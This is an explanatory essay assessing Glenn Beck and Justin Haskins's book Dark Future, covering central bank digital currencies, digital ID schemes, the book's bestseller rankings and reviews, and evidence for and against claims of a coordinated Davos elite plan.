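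Some central bankers have said similar things. Dowd, in *Totalitarian Money?*, quotes a 2020 speech in which Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, said a central bank would have "absolute control on the rules and regulations that will determine the use" of a CBDC, and the technology to enforce them. Glenn Beck's *3 examples of EXACTLY why CBDCs are a THREAT to your freedom* includes a clip of Neel Kashkari, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, saying he could see why China would want a CBDC if it wished to monitor every transaction. Kashkari asked why the American people would support one, and what it could do for them that the payment app Venmo couldn't.

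Dowd, a British economist, dislikes the Great Reset as much as Beck does, but much of his case against CBDCs is practical. He argues that private companies can provide anything useful that a CBDC would, and that people might move their savings from banks into the new currency, making the banks less stable. He also points out that few people have chosen to use CBDCs where they exist.

Governments have already used the banking system in the ways these critics fear. Michel's examples include Canada, which froze protesters' bank accounts in 2022, and Operation Choke Point, in which American officials pressed banks to drop lawful businesses they disfavoured, such as pawnshops. These cases make it more believable that a government would abuse a CBDC, but they also show that it can cut people off from banking without one, so banning CBDCs would leave much of the problem in place.

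Supporters reply that the law and the design of a CBDC could prevent abuse. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had warned that purchases could be blocked, but experts told PolitiFact in April 2023 that American law would not permit this. Legislatures can change laws, so it matters whether engineers can build a system that never collects the data.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested one such design in Project Hamilton. According to PolitiFact, in 2020 they began studying whether a hypothetical central bank digital currency was feasible, and the Boston Fed called the work complete in December 2022. PolitiFact rated false a Facebook video's claim that the project would lead to the "full confiscation" of Americans' savings.

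The researchers explained the design in a technical paper in February 2022. Users keep their digital money in a wallet, a program that holds the secret keys needed to spend it. The central system stores only a hash for each sum of unspent money, not a list of names and balances. A hash is a short string of data, computed here from details such as the amount and the owner's public key. Anyone with the details can compute the hash, but recovering the details from the hash is practically impossible.

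To make a payment, the wallet sends the details and a digital signature. One group of computers checks the signature and checks that the payer isn't creating money. It then passes only hashes to the rest of the system, which deletes the old hashes and adds new ones for the recipient's money and any change. The faster of the two versions the team tested handled 1.7 million transactions a second, so the privacy measures didn't make it too slow for a large country.

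This design would not support Beck's petrol example as it stands, because the central system has no record of whose money it is handling. But the computers that check a payment do receive the amount and the public keys, and an operator could keep copies. The researchers also left open how firms would identify their customers, as laws against money laundering require. Project Hamilton shows that a central bank could choose to hold very little data, though users would have to trust it to keep doing so.

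The British government has offered a similar compromise. RUSI's commentary quotes the government's promise that neither it nor the Bank of England would be able to program a digital pound or restrict how people spend it. But the Bank and the Treasury said a digital pound would not be anonymous, because they need to prevent financial crime.

### Where CBDCs stand

The United States has moved away from creating a digital dollar. On 23 January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to stop any work on creating a CBDC. Dowd describes the order as effectively banning CBDCs. That July the House of Representatives passed the Anti-CBDC Surveillance State Act by 219 votes to 210, but the Senate had not passed it by the end of the year. A law would be harder to undo than the order, which a later president could revoke. When *Dark Future* came out, Capital Research Center's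 reviewer doubted that legislatures would go along with a CBDC, and the House vote supports his view.

Congress has encouraged stablecoins, privately issued digital tokens usually tied to the dollar. Under the GENIUS Act of July 2025, approved issuers must be technically able to freeze or destroy tokens, and must do so when they receive a lawful order. A private digital dollar can therefore have one of the features that Beck fears in a government one.

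In October 2025, the European Central Bank decided to continue preparing a digital euro, with a pilot in 2027 and a launch in 2029 if lawmakers approved it in time. The European Commission's draft law would ban making it programmable, so the money could not be made to expire or be limited to certain goods.

China comes closest to what Beck describes. In October 2020 the city of Shenzhen gave 50,000 lottery winners 200 yuan each in the e-CNY, China's digital currency. They could spend it only at participating shops in one district, and they lost whatever they had not used after about a week. This was programmable money with rules set by a government, though it was a gift and the winners could still pay in other ways. China has since extended the e-CNY to many more cities, but most people in China pay with the private apps Alipay and WeChat Pay. In January 2026 China began treating e-CNY in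 bank-run wallets more like bank deposits, with interest and deposit insurance.

Nigeria shows what can happen when people lose access to cash. Its central bank withdrew old banknotes in early 2023, partly to push people toward digital payments, but didn't supply enough new ones. Dowd calls this a "highly destructive assault on cash". Protests followed, and in March the Supreme Court ordered that the old notes stay in use. Nigeria's CBDC, the eNaira, still had very few users afterwards.

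### Digital identity and the WEF report

*Dark Future* seems to contain much less about digital identity than about digital money. In the Forefront Books edition, the jacket summary lists CBDCs among the elites' tools, but neither it nor any chapter title mentions digital identity. The notes to chapter 4's discussion of blockchain do cite a 2020 article on South Korea's digital driving licences, which a million drivers were using by then. Beck's detailed warnings are in his broadcasts and columns.

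The fullest account of the fears about digital identity is Glenn Beck's *This ‘Digital ID’ would control EVERYTHING in your life*, a radio segment from March 2022. Beck said the WEF wanted a digital ID to "scoop up" people's purchases, medical history, travel, energy use and more. He said the WEF would then use this data to decide whether people could open a bank account, book a trip, vote or collect benefits.

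He was describing the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Digital Agency* (2022), which is mostly about the ordinary problem of people clicking "agree" on privacy notices they haven't read. The WEF's task force suggests that people could state their preferences once and let a trusted intermediary, perhaps an AI agent, apply them everywhere. Biometric Update's *WEF pushes data intermediaries for privacy protection* also describes this as a plan for companies to get data only on the owner's terms.

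Beck's list of permissions comes from a diagram called "Identity in everyday lives", which shows situations where people need to prove who they are, such as opening a bank account, crossing a border or filing taxes. Most of these already required identification. The task force doesn't propose that one authority should use people's histories to decide whether they can do these things. Its example of a judgement based on such data is a bank assessing someone for a loan, which banks have long done.

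Beck had better grounds for concern elsewhere in the report. The task force includes credit and medical histories and online purchases in the "evolving scope" of digital identity. It expects the focus to shift from verified facts about people to "profiles and inferences". It calls data from vaccine records an "incredible public health asset" and says that others could reuse it in controlled conditions without asking for consent. Beck read that passage on air, including the safeguards.

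But he left out the privacy protections the task force favours. It says a good digital ID should reveal only the minimum needed, for example by confirming that someone is over 18 without giving their date of birth. It thinks decentralised systems may be preferable to a central database, and suggests that the authorities should need a warrant to get data from an intermediary.

### Proving identity and tracking people

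A digital ID can let someone prove their age in a bar without the issuer finding out, just as a driving licence does. The issuer signs the information with a secret key and sends it to the person's phone. The bar's device then checks the signature with a matching public key, without contacting the issuer.

Some digital ID systems contact the issuer every time someone uses the ID, so the issuer can build a record of where that person goes. Privacy campaigners call this "phoning home", and in 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and many other groups urged governments not to allow it. Beck's fear of tracking is reasonable for an ID that phones home, but he tends to treat every digital ID as if it worked this way.

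One example is Apple's Digital ID, which lets Americans add passport details to their phones. Beck calls it "control of absolutely everything" in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck sounds the alarm on Apple’s digital ID* (2025). He said such an ID would come to include medical records and determine what people could buy, and he likened it to the mark of the beast in the Book of Revelation. When Apple launched it in November 2025, its main use was at security checkpoints in more than 250 American airports. It was optional and did not replace a physical passport. Apple says the data stays encrypted on the phone, users approve what they share, and the company can't see where they present the ID. Beck's co-host, Stu Burguiere, admitted that the ID sounded appealing, and Beck agreed. Its appeal is a fair reason to watch what Apple and the government add to it later, since people rarely object to something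 convenient.

Britain's plan was closer to Beck's fears because it was compulsory at first. In September 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that by the end of the parliament, everyone would need a digital ID to work in the country. Beck responded in a column, writing that medical records, food purchases, travel and social media activity would all end up in a central database, and that digital currency would "follow soon after". The government planned for the ID to hold a name, date of birth, photograph, and nationality or residency status.

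Beck's objection to making people carry a digital ID was stronger, and many Britons shared it. Nearly three million signed a petition against the scheme. In January 2026 the government dropped the requirement for workers to have the new ID. It still planned to make employers check digitally that new staff had the right to work, but workers could use a passport instead of the new ID.

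## How was the book received, and does its claim of an elite plan hold up?

*Dark Future* came out on Tuesday, 11 July 2023, and had sold 23,845 hardcover copies by that Saturday. It entered Publishers Weekly's Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction chart in third place, behind an official history of the Korean pop group BTS and a guide to a Zelda video game. A week later it was fifth, with another 10,237 copies sold. Carol Roth's *You Will Own Nothing*, a book on a similar theme, was fourth. Roth had interviewed Haskins for TheBlaze.

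The New York Times ranked the book much lower. LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2023), a reprint of the Times list, has it 12th on 30 July, for the same week in which Publishers Weekly had it third. It was 13th on 6 August, 14th on 13 August and 13th again on 20 August. It peaked at 11th on 27 August and had left the top 15 a week later.

### The complaint about the Times list

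About a month after publication, Beck's website complained that raw sales would have put the book seventh on the New York Times list rather than 13th. The site repeated the complaint when promoting a later novel of his, in *Did the New York Times SUPPRESS 'Chasing Embers'?*, and asked whether the newspaper was holding Beck back because of his politics. Its main comparison was with Greg Gutfeld's *The King of Late Night*, which it said had ranked fifth despite selling fewer copies. Gutfeld hosts a comedy show on Fox News, so his success is weak evidence of a bias against conservatives. His book was also 11th, not fifth, on the list that best fits the complaint, which LibraryAware reprinted for 20 August.

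The sales figures are stronger evidence than what Beck's website offered. The table compares seven books in the week ended 22 July, using sales figures from Publishers Weekly and Times rankings from LibraryAware.

| Book | Copies sold | Place on the Times list |
|---|---|---|
| Carol Roth, *You Will Own Nothing* | 10,673 | 12 |
| Glenn Beck, *Dark Future* | 10,237 | 13 |
| J. Randy Taraborrelli, *Jackie* | 9,644 | 4 |
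| Christopher Rufo, *America's Cultural Revolution* | 7,300 | 14 |
| Neil Howe, *The Fourth Turning Is Here* | 7,098 | 6 |
| Ben McKenzie, *Easy Money* | 5,162 | 8 |
| Miles Taylor, *Blowback* | 4,735 | 7 |

Roth, Beck and Rufo, all conservatives, ranked next to each other near the bottom of the list. Taylor, a former Trump official who warned against Trump's return, sold less than half as many copies as Beck but ranked six places higher.

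The New York Times says its rankings reflect sales reported in confidence by thousands of shops and other sellers, which it doesn't name. *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026) says the paper is wary of raw totals because authors have long tried to buy their way onto the list, often through bulk orders by a political committee, a church or a hired firm. Since 1995, the Times has printed a dagger beside books when it detects this. Patrick Healy, an editor who oversees the list, said the paper wants it to show "organic demand".

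Adjustments like that could lower the ranking of any author with a large, organised following, whatever their politics, but they could also hide bias. The Economist compared books with similar sales in 2024 and found that those from conservative publishers were about seven percentage points less likely to make the Times lists. Beck was right that something other than sales was lowering his book's ranking, but outsiders can't determine the cause while the paper doesn't disclose which sellers it uses.

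### Reviewers and readers

No major newspaper or left-leaning magazine seems to have reviewed *Dark Future*. Publishers Weekly's *TikTok Boom* (2023), a weekly round-up of the charts, gave it one sentence, mostly paraphrasing the publisher's description. The most substantial review came from Capital Research Center, which is on the same side of politics as the book, and the reviewer had already criticized the World Economic Forum in an article that January.

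The reviewer found the discussions of AI and human genetic engineering useful and thought the account of Putin's ideology went deeper than most. He or she also credited Beck and Haskins with avoiding claims they can't substantiate, and wrote that "this is not a conspiracy-theory tome". But the reviewer complained that Beck writes the way he talks on the radio, that his facts often seemed unconnected, and that the 430 pages of text should have been 300 to 350. The reviewer also thought that anyone who had followed the subject would find much of the book familiar.

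The reviewer's main objection is that Beck and Haskins, like many American conservatives, overestimate their opponents. Voters or legislators eventually have to accept the sacrifices that plans made at Davos require, and they often refuse. The reviewer's example is the private car, which 91 percent of households have come to expect. The reviewer cites a British by-election in July 2023, when the Conservatives narrowly held Boris Johnson's old seat after campaigning against London's charge on older, more polluting vehicles.

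Later events undercut that example. London's Labour mayor extended the charge to the whole city within six weeks and won re-election the next year, and his party took the seat in the 2024 general election. The reviewer's other example, California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, has gone as the review expected. In June 2025 Trump signed a resolution of Congress cancelling the federal permission the state needed, and California challenged this in court.

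The review also appeals to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners can never know enough to run an economy. Only the people on the spot know which machine is idle or how much a customer would pay to avoid a long drive. Their knowledge changes daily, and much of it is never written down. Prices carry some of it to strangers, who can respond to a shortage without knowing what caused it. A planner who overrides prices loses that information, so even if the elites who meet at Davos were united, they would probably mismanage the world they wanted to design.

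The reviewer limits this to the period before superintelligence, since a vastly more capable AI might do what human planners can't. More computing power wouldn't solve the whole problem, because some of the knowledge Hayek meant doesn't exist until people face a real price and choose. But Hayek's argument is about whether planning works, while Beck and Haskins worry mostly about control, which takes much less knowledge. A government can stop one person from buying petrol without understanding the petrol market, and the Soviet Union controlled its citizens for decades despite planning its economy badly.

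Ordinary readers were far more enthusiastic. By January 2026, 319 people had rated the Forefront Books edition on Goodreads, giving it an average of 4.4 out of five. Five stars came from 188 of them, four from 94, three from 27, and one or two from ten. But that is fewer than one rating for every hundred copies sold in the first two weeks, and most people who finish and rate a Glenn Beck book already like him.

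The few complaints come mainly from sympathetic readers. A fan of Beck's radio show found the book repetitive, another reader agreed with most of it but thought it too gloomy, and a third was "hugely disappointed" that Beck had been so polite about the elites. Several admirers treat the book's notes as proof of its argument. One mentions 1,500 notes and another more than 11,000. The second figure is implausibly high, since it would mean an average of over 130 notes per page of the notes section.

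### The charge of conspiracy theory

Critics on the left mostly wrote about the Great Reset theory in general. In The Intercept (2020), the Canadian author Naomi Klein said the theory claimed to expose "something no one ever attempted to hide". She said that most of what it described wasn't happening, and that some of it should be. She thought it mixed fair criticism with dangerous fantasies about vaccines. PolitiFact noted that the theory became popular with followers of QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy movement, and that some versions are antisemitic. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, found that the neo-Nazi Andrew Anglin had claimed the coronavirus was manufactured to bring in the new system.

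Beck clarified his position in *Propaganda Wars* (October 2024), which continues the argument of *Dark Future*. According to The Federalist's review, he says elites don't plan particular crises but prepare thoroughly for every kind, exaggerate whichever one arrives, and then offer more government and new technology as the only answer. His example is Event 201, a 2019 exercise that rehearsed the response to a pandemic. Beck refers back to *Dark Future* as a warning of a "technocratic hellscape" of AI, government digital currencies and bio-tracking devices, "all of which are being designed by Davos elites as we speak". The reviewer liked *Propaganda Wars* but found little new in it beyond a plan for readers to send TheBlaze evidence of corruption.

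Preparing for a crisis and exploiting it is ordinary political behaviour, which makes Beck's version more plausible. His version is also very hard to disprove, because governments should rehearse for pandemics anyway, and a rehearsal looks the same whether the people running it want to save lives or gain power.

Beck and Haskins also helped spread the wider theory. Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, counts Haskins among the Great Reset's early critics in June 2020. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The 'Great Reset'* quotes his opinion piece from that month, in which he said the plan was to "destroy the global capitalist economy and reform the Western world". Schwab's article had called for changes to taxes, subsidies and investment, which would fall far short of destroying capitalism. Alex Friedfeld, a researcher on extremism quoted by KVIA, said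 that well-known hosts such as Beck and Tucker Carlson "normalize these conspiracies" for millions of people. He is worried about what audiences turn to next, a concern that would apply even if every quotation in *Dark Future* were accurate.

Haskins told Roth that the book shows "the elites' blueprint, in their own words", which is a good answer to anyone who thinks he and Beck invented the Great Reset. Klein points out that nobody hid it, but this does little to weaken their case, since they rely on published documents. The Renew Democracy Initiative considers the conspiracy theories wild but still blames Davos for encouraging them. It argues that social contracts normally belong to nations, and that one drawn up by business leaders across borders "reinforces the idea that the masses are being ruled".

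### From shared goals to coordination

Quotations can show that elites publish shared goals, but Beck and Haskins also need to show that these people coordinate and can impose their plan on everyone else.

The shared goals are real, at least in what companies publish. In a column quoted in The Bulwark's *The Problem With Hating ESG*, Haskins pointed out that 96 percent of the world's 250 largest companies publish ESG reports. He takes this as a sign of a campaign to push the economy to the left. The Bulwark, a centre-right outlet opposed to Trump, suggests that if nearly every large company does it, it is probably good for business. Both read too much into the figure, since a company may publish a report because investors or regulators expect one, and then change very little. The Bulwark accepts that some firms use ESG to look greener than they are, and it cites critics who say every important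 environmental measure has worsened while ESG investing has grown.

The best evidence of coordination is the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, which Beck and Haskins call "the Great Reset movement's greatest victory yet". Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England and later Canada's prime minister, launched it in April 2021 as an umbrella for separate alliances of banks, insurers, asset managers and other firms. By the Glasgow climate summit that November, it had more than 450 members with $130 trillion in assets. Members promised to bring the emissions linked to their lending, investments or insurance to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets.

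Competing firms had therefore agreed on a common goal for using other people's money without a vote in any legislature. Conservatives had reason to object to that, and some of it may have been illegal. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had worked together to cut coal production. The companies denied it, and in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead.

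### How much could they impose?

The alliance had very little power over its members. When American banks objected in 2022 to stricter rules from a United Nations climate campaign, the alliance stopped requiring members to follow them. Vanguard left the alliance's group for asset managers that December, seven months before *Dark Future* came out. In May 2023, Republican attorneys general from 23 states wrote to the insurers' group, warning that its targets might break antitrust law. Most of the big insurers left within weeks, and the group closed in April 2024.

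The banks' climate alliance lasted a little longer, until October 2025. The six largest American banks had all left between Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration in January 2025, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS followed in the summer of 2025. BlackRock left the asset managers' group in January 2025, and that group then suspended its work. Many of these firms kept their own climate targets, so the goals partly survived without the coordination.

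Capital Research Center's reviewer already thought the "greatest victory" looked hollow when only the insurers' alliance had fallen apart. Beck and Haskins could answer that the alliances collapsed because conservatives fought them, as the book had urged. That is partly true, and a warning shouldn't count as wrong because people acted on it. But the alliances collapsed under mild resistance compared with the power the book describes. Letters, lawsuits and one election were enough to convince some of the world's richest firms that staying in the alliances wasn't worth the legal and political trouble.

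Businesses also opposed the campaign against ESG. The Bulwark reports that North Dakota legislators rejected one anti-ESG bill 90 to 3 after bankers objected to being told whom to serve. Kansas dropped a strict version of another such bill after the state pension fund warned of $3.6 billion in losses over ten years. A finance professor estimated that a Texas law barring cities from using certain banks had added $300 million to $500 million to borrowing costs in eight months. Haskins, whose team graded the 2024 presidential candidates on their opposition to ESG, wanted laws to stop banks and insurers from considering ESG at all.

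### Owning nothing

The prediction that people will own nothing by 2030 can be checked against the American home-ownership rate, the share of occupied homes whose owners live in them. Since 1965 the rate has stayed between about 63 and 69 percent. It fell from 65.9 percent in the spring of 2023, just before the book appeared, to 65.0 percent two years later. If it kept falling at that pace, it would still be within its normal range in 2030.

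The homeownership rate does miss some of what worries people. A 30-year-old who can't afford to leave home doesn't lower it, because a parent's house still counts as owner-occupied. The National Association of Realtors reported in 2025 that the typical first-time buyer was 40, the oldest on record. Large investors are also concentrated in some cities. The Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress, found in 2024 that they owned about 3 percent of single-family rental homes nationally but 25 percent in Atlanta. In January 2026 Trump said he would ban large investors from buying more single-family homes. High prices, high mortgage rates and too little building explain most of the difficulty, and all of these can happen without a plan from Davos.

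The line in the WEF's video comes from an essay by the Danish politician Ida Auken, which the WEF published in 2016. Auken imagined a city where people borrow or rent everything they need. She later added a note saying that the city was not her utopia and that she wanted to start a discussion about where technology was heading.

### The World Economic Forum since 2025

Schwab resigned as the WEF's chairman in April 2025, after an anonymous letter accused him of misconduct. He denied the accusations, and in August an investigation for the WEF's board reported finding no material wrongdoing. The board then chose two interim co-chairs, André Hoffmann of the drug company Roche and Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock.

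Fink suited Beck's argument well because his firm, BlackRock, is the one that critics of ESG attack most often. But by then Fink had stopped using the term ESG, saying that politics had ruined it. BlackRock backed 47 percent of shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues in its 2021 voting year and fewer than 2 percent in 2025. Trump was one of the main speakers at the next Davos meeting, in January 2026, and used part of his speech to mock Europe's wind turbines.
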